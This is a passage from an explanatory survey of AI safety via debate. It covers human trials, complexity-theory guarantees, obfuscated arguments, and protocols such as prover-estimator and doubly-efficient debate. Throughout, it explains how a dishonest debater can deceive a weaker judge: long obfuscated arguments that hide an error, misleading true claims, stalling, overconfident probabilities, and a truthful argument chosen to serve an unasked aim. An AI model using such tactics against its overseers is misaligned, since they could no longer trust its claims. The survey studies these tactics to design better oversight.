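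The yes-or-no rule had weaknesses too. Alice could ask a question so obscure that two honest people might easily disagree about it, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, and nobody in the exchange found a way to stop this. The rule would also lose some of the partner's judgement, because a person can see that "dog" and "canine" are the same answer in one debate and importantly different in another. And Bob's team could agree to say "yes" to everything. One suggestion was to reverse the question at random, so that one teammate might have to say whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it isn't. The person who had proposed the rule replied that Alice could instead word her question so that a "yes" helped her own case.

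*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a simpler version. When a debater is cross-examined, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers instead. This removes the guess, so debaters can't win by gambling on one. It also gives them a reason to write clear notes, since a confused teammate could contradict them.

### Misleading implications

A dishonest debater can also mislead with an incomplete argument whose claims are all true, such as the argument that the melting ice cube lowers the water level. An opponent who has to recurse on one of the claims then has no false claim to challenge.

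The fix was to add a standard question to every round: "Given the questions and answers in this round, which overall answer is better?" Barnes and Christiano call an argument over this question a meta-debate. The honest debater can recurse on it and explain what the opponent's facts leave out. The February rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure, but the new question gave them a place in every round.

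By then, the revised rules had debaters break the problem into subquestions with answers, and let them offer alternatives to each other's answers. The judge only had to decide which of two answers was better. Debaters no longer argued about whether claims were true, because some sentences are hard to call either true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

### Looping, and paying to choose the next topic

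The team also had to decide who should choose the next topic. In the early tests the dishonest debater chose, to make the tests harder. If the chooser is instead picked at random each time, the honest debater gets a chance to pursue a flaw, but the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they are picked, so that the debate never reaches something the judge can understand. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that kept producing draws would be unusable.

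So Barnes and Christiano required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them, picked at random, chooses. If neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and gains ten for winning the debate. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can spend four rounds exposing it and still finish six points ahead. A dishonest debater can do the same, but will not recover those four points if the honest argument contains no mistake. The penalty must be large enough to discourage stalling but small enough that an honest debater can follow a long argument to its end and still come out ahead. The reasoning also depends on the honest debater knowing which part of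 the argument to pursue.

### Uncertain claims and scoring rules

When the honest answer is a probability, a judge who simply picks the better answer can reward overconfidence. Suppose the evidence supports a claim with 98% probability. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater's figure looks better, so a model trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

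Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Their rule compares the probabilities that the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. One version takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater gave that outcome 99.99% and the honest debater 98%, so the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points. When it is false, the honest debater gave that outcome 2% and the dishonest debater 0.01%, so the honest debater gains ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points. Across 100 such claims, the dishonest debater would typically gain about 2 points on the 98 true ones and lose about 10.6 on the two false ones.

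Probabilities raise another difficulty when claims depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater is sure of their answer, so they know that A and B can't both be true, but they don't know which is false. If they give each claim a 50% chance, a judge who treats the two as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore let earlier answers affect later ones. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that if A is true, B has a 0% chance.

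### Outside judges and opponents

The team also made some changes that an experiment between AI systems might not need. Paid judges from another online service, Positly, often seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team gave candidates a short test. It accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful people who would still find the debate problems hard. To stop debaters from arguing about the wording of a problem, the team added a "question-definer", who could say what the problem meant but didn't see the debate or know the answer.

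In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited outsiders to attack the rules. Barnes wanted people who knew physics, were good at argument and deception, and believed that a dishonest strategy should be able to win. They would face trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes for the final round. Outsiders who expected the rules to fail would have tested them better than the people who wrote them. Barnes planned to start with a few, fix any problems in the experiment itself, and then bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

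The December update says that the revised rules dealt with the earlier problems but not with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain an error that neither debater can locate. An honest debater therefore doesn't know which claim to attack, or which choice of topic is worth giving something up for.

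## What proofs show when debaters have unlimited computing power

The trials with human debaters gave reasons for using recursion and cross-examination, but no guarantee that either works. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, can give guarantees for an idealised debate in which the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters can carry out any computation, however long. Theorists rate a protocol by the hardest class of yes-or-no questions on which honest play wins.

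### Four classes of questions

A "fast" algorithm here runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a question 100 symbols long takes about 10,000 steps. An exponential algorithm might take 2^100 steps, a number with 31 digits.

| Class | Which questions it contains | How a polynomial-time judge can settle them |
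| --- | --- | --- |
| P | A polynomial-time algorithm can answer them | Alone |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | With one advisor, who supplies the proof |
| PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | With two debaters |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long | With two debaters and cross-examination |

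A large sudoku shows the difference between P and NP. It may be very hard to fill in, but a completed grid is easy to check. PSPACE includes harder questions, such as who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most theorists believe PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues used these classes to compare ways of training AI systems. In supervised learning, the judge has to supply the answers, which corresponds to P. In reinforcement learning with a single system, the judge only has to recognise a good answer, which corresponds to NP.

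### Why debate reaches PSPACE

In a debate with only two statements, where Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", Alice can win if there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge says yes. In logical notation this is ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question and H is the judge. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". With a fixed number of statements, debate reaches a fixed level of a hierarchy of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, because every PSPACE question can be written in this alternating form, by a textbook theorem.

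*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the mathematics behind these proofs to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues, which predates AI debate and used different terms.

Debate of this kind can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues point out that a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate one after another, reusing the same memory each time, so it would need only about as much memory as one transcript takes up.

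A single advisor can also prove the answer to any problem in PSPACE if the judge may ask it random questions. The proof of this result turns the problem into algebra, and there is no obvious way to do the same with an argument in English. Debate doesn't need this step, because the opponent only has to point to a mistake.

### Halving a computation of 1,024 steps

Suppose a computation starts with the number 1, and each step multiplies the current number by 3 and keeps the last two digits. After 1,024 steps the number is 81, but Alice claims it is 83. The judge has time to check one step. (This example has shortcuts, but many long computations have none that anyone knows of.)

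Alice must say what the number was halfway through. Bob then says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Round | Stretch in dispute | Alice's claim about the midpoint | Half that Bob challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steps 0 to 1,024, from 1 to 83 | 41 at step 512 | Later |
| 2 | Steps 512 to 1,024, from 41 to 83 | 23 at step 768 | Earlier |
| 3 | Steps 512 to 768, from 41 to 23 | 43 at step 640 | Earlier |
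| 4 to 9 | Half as long each time | A number that fits the later half | Earlier |
| 10 | Steps 512 to 514, from 41 to 67 | 89 at step 513 | Earlier |

After ten rounds, the dispute is about whether 41 becomes 89 in one step. The judge multiplies 41 by 3, gets 123, keeps 23 and rules against Alice. Her numbers fit together everywhere else, and from step 513 onwards they lead correctly to 83. She would have lost whatever midpoints she chose, because if both halves of a stretch are right, the whole stretch is right, so a false claim always leaves at least one false half. If she had told the truth, Bob would have ended up challenging a correct step.

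Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so about a million steps take twenty rounds and 2^*n* steps take *n*. This is enough to reach PSPACE, because a computer with *m* bits of memory, counting everything that determines its next step, can be in at most 2^*m* states. If it runs longer, it must repeat a state and so loop forever. Any computation that finishes therefore needs at most *m* halvings, and each midpoint takes *m* bits to write down.

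### Which parts need replies

Bob has to see Alice's midpoint before he chooses a half. If he chose without seeing it, Alice could put the mistake in either half, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Alice also has to know Bob's choice before she gives the next midpoint. Otherwise she would have to give a midpoint for every stretch he might choose, which means writing out all 1,023 intermediate numbers.

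The debaters can also take simultaneous turns. Bob can then challenge each midpoint one round later, and the same dispute takes twenty rounds.

A single reply is enough if the transcript can be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out the result of every operation, and Bob then points to one that is wrong. With 1,024 simple logical operations, the judge reads ten bits to learn which one Bob picked, then three more for its two inputs and its output. The paper calls this cross-examination, but it doesn't involve frozen copies.

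Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge needs to read very few bits to settle any question that debate can settle efficiently. The number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They give a figure of about 20 bits for a question of a million bits, but that is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. Their upper limit depends on how many operations the judge's own checking takes, and is 43 bits for a trillion operations. The method assumes that the debaters know exactly how the judge reaches a verdict. Debaters wouldn't know this about a human judge, and the paper leaves language-model judges as an open problem.

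### Where halving fails

In the example, the whole state of the computation was a two-digit number. A computation that runs for exponentially many steps can also fill an exponential amount of memory. Its state is then too long to write in the transcript, so Alice can only describe the midpoint loosely.

At first this does little harm, because the starting state and the claimed final state are exact. Bob can work out which midpoint follows from the start and which would lead to Alice's ending. If he asks about a bit on which they differ, he learns from her answer which half to attack. After a couple of rounds, though, the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch are all described loosely. Alice's midpoint may have exponentially many readings that fit the earlier half and exponentially many that fit the later half, but none that fits both. Whichever half Bob attacks, she picks a reading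 that fits it, and he can't ask enough questions to rule them all out. Barnes and colleagues saw this as the formal version of the argument about the iceberg, in which the debater kept changing what "the iceberg" meant.

Halving also requires each step to have only one correct result. Suppose Alice claims that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. The chance of this is 1 in 2^1,000, but Bob has no step to challenge because any single toss could have come up heads. Irving and colleagues note that fixing the random numbers in advance would solve this in theory, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game. Bob could sometimes point to a suspicious statistic, such as the number of heads, but they don't believe he would always have one. They left chance events as an open problem.

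### How cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for one bit of one state, such as bit 7 of the state after step 512. The copy has to answer without knowing which half he plans to attack.

Suppose that Alice's copies favour one answer to each such question. Those answers together form a complete record of the computation. Nobody could write it down, but Alice is as committed to it as if she had. If her final answer is wrong, the record must contain a wrong step, and Bob repeatedly halves the computation until only that step is left. One step involves few enough bits for the judge to read them all. If Alice gives the bits in her record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks her copies about that bit several times and shows the judge an answer that contradicts hers.

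If her copies have no settled answer to some question, Bob can show the judge that they disagree.

Alice can claim that an exponentially long proof exists and have her copies answer questions about its individual symbols, while Bob steers the debate to a mistake in it. Debate can therefore cover exponentially long proofs as well as exponentially long computations, which raises the limit to NEXP. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also gives NEXP as the limit for cross-examination.

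### Predicting the opponent

The argument requires Bob to know what Alice's copies would say. He can't find out just by asking, because the mistake may be one bit among exponentially many, so he has to predict her whole record. With unlimited computing power and a copy of her trained weights, he could simulate her. Within the theory, this deals with the objection that two copies of a model might think about different things, since an unlimited debater, unlike a real model, has time to think about everything.

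Even with perfect prediction, each debater has a reason to change strategy whenever the other settles on one. Suppose Alice is defending a false answer, so her record must contain a mistake. Bob wins if he knows where the mistake is, but if he settles on a fixed plan of attack, Alice can move it to a place he won't look. She can't let each copy choose the place at random, because the copies would contradict each other.

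The same thing happens in the team version of rock-paper-scissors that Barnes and colleagues used as an illustration. Teammates must make the same move. If each chose at random, they would match only a third of the time, so a team does best to settle on one move. The other team can predict that move and beat it, which gives the first team a reason to switch.

Whether this game has an equilibrium depends on whether teammates can change strategy separately. If they could, random play by all four players would be an equilibrium, because nobody can improve their chance of matching a partner who chooses at random. But the players are copies of one model, so training changes teammates together, and no pair of strategies is stable. Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate itself has no equilibrium, but didn't prove it.

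Their suspicion weakens the NEXP result. Ordinary turn-based debate always has a best strategy, so we can ask what happens when both sides play optimally. For cross-examination, though, the argument shows that an honest debater can beat any lying strategy it can predict. If the strategies never settle, training might keep producing new lies and new answers to them.

### What a complexity class means for real debates

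Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from it that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what debaters can learn to do. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, extended the comparison to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He ranks market making between ordinary debate and debate with cross-examination. The rankings are lower bounds, so a protocol might be stronger than its rank suggests.

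Readers of Hubinger's post questioned how informative such a ranking could be. A complexity class describes how the computation needed grows as questions get longer, but people have fixed limits. One reader said he could solve a small logic puzzle from a class thought to lie outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, a problem in P. Another argued that no physical machine could play optimally on problems this hard, so proofs about optimal play don't establish that any system we could build is safe. The reply was that such proofs still give some reason for trust, but that developers also need guarantees for systems that don't play optimally.

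The mechanism behind the PSPACE proof is probably more relevant to natural-language debate than the complexity class is. Debaters narrow a large disagreement to a small one, and they would hope to expose a lie in an ordinary argument the same way. But a dispute about where to go on vacation has no exact midpoint. Irving and colleagues say narrowing works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works for evidence in general.

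The proof also assumes that the judge never gets the last step wrong. A liar will put the mistake where the judge is most likely to miss it. A judge who is right about 95% of small steps could still decide most debates wrongly if the liar knows which steps make up the other 5%, so the judge's average accuracy on small steps is a poor guide to how well recursion will work.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the goal of this theory to cryptography, where proofs hold under clear assumptions and match how systems behave in practice. Unlimited computing power is a clear assumption, but no real debater has it. Debaters with limited power face the problem of obfuscated arguments, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that the 2018 protocol can then fail even if they are equally powerful.

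## Debaters with limited computing power: obfuscated arguments and the protocols built against them

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes that Bob has enough computing power to find any mistake in Alice's argument. Real debaters don't, and in 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often take advantage of this. Alice makes an argument so long that neither debater can find the error in it, though both know there is one. This is called an obfuscated argument, and the rules for recursion and cross-examination don't stop it.

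### How to build an obfuscated argument

The recipe starts with an answer that Alice has to defend. She looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and give her answer real support if the judge accepts it. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. She defends each of those two claims in the same way, and repeats the process for each new claim this produces.

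Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how this hides the error. Suppose F is false and Alice has to defend it. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true. She then uses another such statement, B, to defend the first claim, and a third, C, to defend the second, which gives her four claims.

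| Alice's claim | When it is false |
| --- | --- |
| If B, then A | B is true and A is false |
| If the claim above holds, then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A and C are both true |
| If the claim above holds, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four cases must hold, so exactly one claim is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true. Bob knows that F is false, so he knows there is a mistake. But if the judge asks him about any particular claim, he can honestly say only that it has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

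Their other example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Bob says truthfully that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and gives the test and a proof that the test works. Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be wrong. If Bob could always tell which range to attack, he could keep narrowing it until he found a factor, which is believed to be far beyond any existing computer. So he can say only that at least one of her claims must be false.

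### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Alice can likewise claim that one of the steps in Bob's proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. The judge now has two complicated arguments, and each debater defends one and insists that the other has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be right, and so will almost every step in Alice's. A judge with time to check enough steps to notice the difference wouldn't need recursion, because each side could write out its whole argument for checking.

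Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are easy to find, while factors are hard. The judge would then hold Alice's failure to name a mistake against her, but not Bob's failure to name a factor against him.

They had more trouble with physics. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no easy way for a judge to tell these from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. They partly wrote out two for comparison, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half finished. The debaters' largest disagreement on any single step was about 100% versus 96% confidence, so a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

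Bob can't easily explain why Alice's argument looks suspicious. An experienced physicist may well feel that her setup of the problem is needlessly messy, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. Bob may believe the right answer for the same kind of reason, in which case even his honest argument has to differ from how he reached his conclusion.

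A few people built these arguments by hand and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. The trials therefore show that people can make such arguments, but not how often a trained model would.

### Why recursion is the weak point

Recursion saves the judge's time by leaving most of the argument unread. This works if whoever chooses which subclaim to examine knows where the mistake is. If Bob has to guess, and Alice offers ten subclaims in each of four rounds, he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the one false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that in training, Alice would typically get away with thousands of lies before the judge caught one. Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem, because it forces Alice to settle what she means, and obfuscated arguments don't rely on ambiguity.

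Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can run only polynomial-time algorithms, debate can solve only problems in the complexity class MA, which is much like NP but also lets the judge toss coins. One side has to write out a complete proof, so the debaters can't use the exponentially long arguments that had made debate look so powerful.

### Doubly-efficient debate: writing out every step

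Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept that limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and ask how cheaply a judge can check an argument that Alice has written out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains their protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a set of instructions: find the published studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results with a given statistical method. Anyone who follows them has to make many small judgements, such as whether a flaw is "clear". The debate then has three steps:

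1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down everything she does. Wherever they call for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads only that step and consults human judgement at most once. If the step is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

Bob doesn't have to guess here, because he can check every step for about as much work as it took Alice to write them.

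| Party | What they do | Cost when the instructions take *T* steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest Alice | Writes out every step | Slightly more than *T* |
| Honest Bob | Checks every step and names a wrong one | Slightly more than *T* |
| Judge | Checks the step that Bob named | At most one human judgement, however large *T* is |
| Dishonest debater | Anything | Unlimited, without improving the odds |

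Debate could save the judge a lot of work. Robert Moses drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. A lawyer would have to read the whole text carefully to catch those phrases. In a debate, an opponent as skilled as Moses would point them out.

#### When human judgements vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so in one version of the protocol Alice states, at each step, the probability that the answer is yes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes this version in detail. After Alice states her probability, the debaters together pick a random number that decides whether they record a yes or a no. Each gets half of the number from a fresh copy of the other, so neither can control the result. Bob may stop the debate at any step and say that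 Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples human answers to that question and compares the share of yeses with her probability.

This version is called "debate with cross-examination", but the term means something different here. Bob is the cross-examiner, and he checks each figure and decides whether to stop the debate. The frozen copies of Alice only supply random numbers, and Bob never asks them what she meant.

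The number of samples doesn't depend on how long the argument is, but it is large. Holland and colleagues give it as 192*d*² log 100, where *d* is at least 150. That comes to about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. Proofs like this tend to use generous constants, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer samples but give a weaker guarantee.

#### Where this leaves long arguments

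A model may answer a question quickly using patterns it learned in training. Justifying that answer in steps small enough for a person to follow might take an argument as long as the training data. Alice couldn't write an argument that long, so an efficient way to check it wouldn't help. The 2026 result that a judge needs to read only a few bits doesn't remove this limit, because Alice would still have to write the whole argument.

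Bringing back recursion would shorten Alice's argument, but Bob could still have to guess which step is false. Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 of her own steps, each of which would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. If she writes out her 1,000 steps and expands only the one Bob picks, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But some of her steps may be claims that neither debater can check, such as "this number has no factor in this range". If exactly one of those claims is false, Bob has to guess which one to pick, even with only two levels of recursion.

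*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob could test whether Alice is bluffing by multiplying two primes of his own and asking a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, he has shown that Alice claims to know things she doesn't.

This only works if Alice can't distinguish Bob's test from a real question, and for some problems Bob can't make such a test. Bitcoin's proof-of-work puzzles are one example, because it is hard to make even one with a known solution. A reader asked why the copy wouldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that this could count against Alice if the test and the original question were known to be about equally hard, but that nobody knew how to make this idea precise.

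### Prover-estimator debate: betting on where the error is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, instead of having to find the mistake in her argument. Alice then has to find something wrong with his estimates, which she can't do if neither of them can locate the mistake.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob says how likely the answer is to be yes, and Alice gets a small reward that depends on how far his estimate agrees with her.
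2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A rule fixed in advance turns these into a new probability for the question. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
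5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the new question, with Bob's estimate for it carried over, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human verdict on the remaining subclaim takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

#### An example with ten subclaims

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims that all have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that her answer has a 0% chance of being right, that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, and that exactly one of the ten is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by checking them for contradictions.

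She then picks a subclaim for a person to judge and says that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to pick out the false subclaim himself and would have failed nine times out of ten.

Bob has to be able to say that exactly one of the ten claims is false. If he could only give a separate probability of 90% for each, the judge would multiply them and get a 35% chance that all ten are true. Alice could then collect a reward, because 35% contradicts the 0% Bob started with.

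#### Why Bob can keep up

Bob's probabilities have to be good enough that Alice can't tell, on average over many questions, whether a set of answers was drawn from them or is the truth. The paper calls this indistinguishability. Bob can still be wrong about any particular subclaim. Similarly, a weather forecaster might say 30% on days when nobody can tell whether it will rain. If it rains on 30% of those days, and no rival can pick out the ones when 30% was too low, a rival can't make money by betting against the forecast.

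The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them so that she no longer can, and a limited number of adjustments is enough. The resulting Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. But nobody could build him this way, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him.

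#### Stability

The example also shows how a dishonest Bob could cheat an honest Alice. Suppose her answer is right and all ten subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same figures as before. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the answer but by only 10 about each subclaim. Alice knows he is lying but can point only to a small error in each subclaim. With 100 subclaims, each error would be one percentage point.

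The protocol therefore guarantees a reward only for honest arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the main answer's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. When ρ is low, if Bob is badly wrong about a claim, he must also be noticeably wrong about at least one of its parts.

| How the subclaims support the main claim | Lowest ρ |
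| --- | --- |
| All ten must be true | 10 |
| Most of 99 papers must support it, and 50 do | 50 |
| Most papers must support it, and two-thirds do | 4 |

In the last case, a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If Bob denies the conclusion altogether, his estimate for at least one of the papers in favour must be at least 25 points too low. His error can shrink by at most a factor of four each round, so the protocol makes each round worth four times as much as the one before. However long he keeps lying, Alice's eventual gain makes up for her earlier losses.

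#### The theorem

Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim. The theorem has two parts:

- Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument. She can then earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *p* is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can reduce by doing more computation.

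With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, she earns at most 60% of that, plus η. So training should push her towards correct answers, as long as η is small compared with 1/256.

The second part doesn't require stability. Bob can defeat an unstable argument from Alice whether or not it is honest, so she may miss a reward she deserved, but she can't reliably use such an argument to win an undeserved one. *Avoiding Obfuscation* describes this as erring on the side of safety. Alice therefore has a reason to look for a stable argument if one exists.

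Bob's computation grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*)/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. The protocol saves the most work over checking everything when ρ is much smaller than *q*, but that requires a fair number of subclaims, which greatly increases Bob's computation. The paper treats *q* as a constant, which is normal in complexity theory but gives little idea of how much computation a real debate would need.

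The guarantee is also weaker than those for earlier protocols. It holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response (a Stackelberg equilibrium). The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who are among the paper's current authors, found and corrected the mistake. The table above uses the corrected definition, from July 2026.

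### How many honest arguments are stable?

Barnes admired the formal work in the 2025 version but didn't think it should change many people's minds about obfuscated arguments. She found the title a little misleading. She thought a judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was to still accept long honest arguments. She thought the protocol still failed on the examples from 2020.

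The protocol's defenders asked whether she disagreed with the result or already knew it. If she had always seen that the problem affected only whether honest arguments are accepted, the result might still be news to others. They agreed that the paper didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. One reader observed that requiring stable arguments rules out any argument in which errors build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

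The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. *Avoiding Obfuscation* acknowledges that the protocol can't tell true from false when the argument is unstable. It suggests that debaters could give mathematical subclaims as proofs that software can check, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barnes's physics questions fit neither category well, because their arguments are long chains in which each step matters, but they are written in ordinary language that no proof checker can read.

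Barnes was interested in a different solution. In the RSA example, the debaters understand primality tests well enough to see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but they have no such understanding of where the factors are. A protocol that could detect this difference might accept long, unstable arguments when the debaters can tell which steps are right, but nobody in the exchange had such a protocol.

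Another reader asked what happens if people make systematic errors, such as rating any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could use these errors to make the human verdicts contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. The answer was that this is a serious problem for all methods of this kind and the protocol doesn't solve it.

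### Choosing what to check by its importance

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit. If it is, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate moves to that one. After *d* rounds, a person judges the subclaim they have reached.

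If Alice says that two-thirds of papers support a claim, Bob can pick one of those papers at random. If most papers actually oppose the claim, at least a quarter of the ones she counts as supporting it don't, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking one of these. He can do this without knowing which papers are bad. He only needs to understand how the argument is structured, which is much easier than finding the flaw, and easier than producing indistinguishable probabilities.

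Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. An honest Alice wins every time, so a single loss shows that she is lying. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates are enough to catch a lying Alice with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take 970,299 judgements. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

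The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it uses people only by asking them questions. Any such protocol needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^*d*. When every step of an argument has to be right, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the protocol does no better than checking everything. A protocol could improve on this only by using some structure in human judgement. The usual mathematical way of doing so is a little like reading the judge's source code, and the paper expresses doubt that it could work for people.

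This all assumes that the human verdict is correct by definition. If the judge got 1% of the final subclaims wrong at random, an honest Alice would lose about three of her 293 debates, and a liar might lose only about seven. One loss would no longer prove that Alice was lying, and telling the two apart reliably would take more debates.

### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Most of this theory assumes that debaters already know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how debaters could learn this. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each one, they propose an answer and argue about it, then learn the judge's verdict but not the right answer. The paper measures success by how few wrong answers they propose over the series.

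In some constructed cases, debaters who try to beat each other never learn, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. In the cooperative version, the second debater still raises objections, but chooses the ones that will get the most informative verdict from the judge. This doesn't make cooperation safe, because both debaters in this model want to find the truth from the start. The 2018 proposal set debaters against each other because cooperating debaters might collude.

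Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can lead debaters to make many more mistakes. In some problems, debaters with a perfect judge need make no more than *m* mistakes, but if the judge is wrong *k* times, they make a number of mistakes proportional to *m* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes can stay close to *k*. The researchers constructed these problems as worst cases, so they don't show how a typical training run would go. They suggest, though, that a judge's error rate may be a poor guide to the error rate of the debaters it trains.

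### Winning honestly with another aim

A debater could also give only correct answers and still use the debate for another purpose. In an example from Holland and colleagues, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice argues truthfully that it is, but chooses her evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

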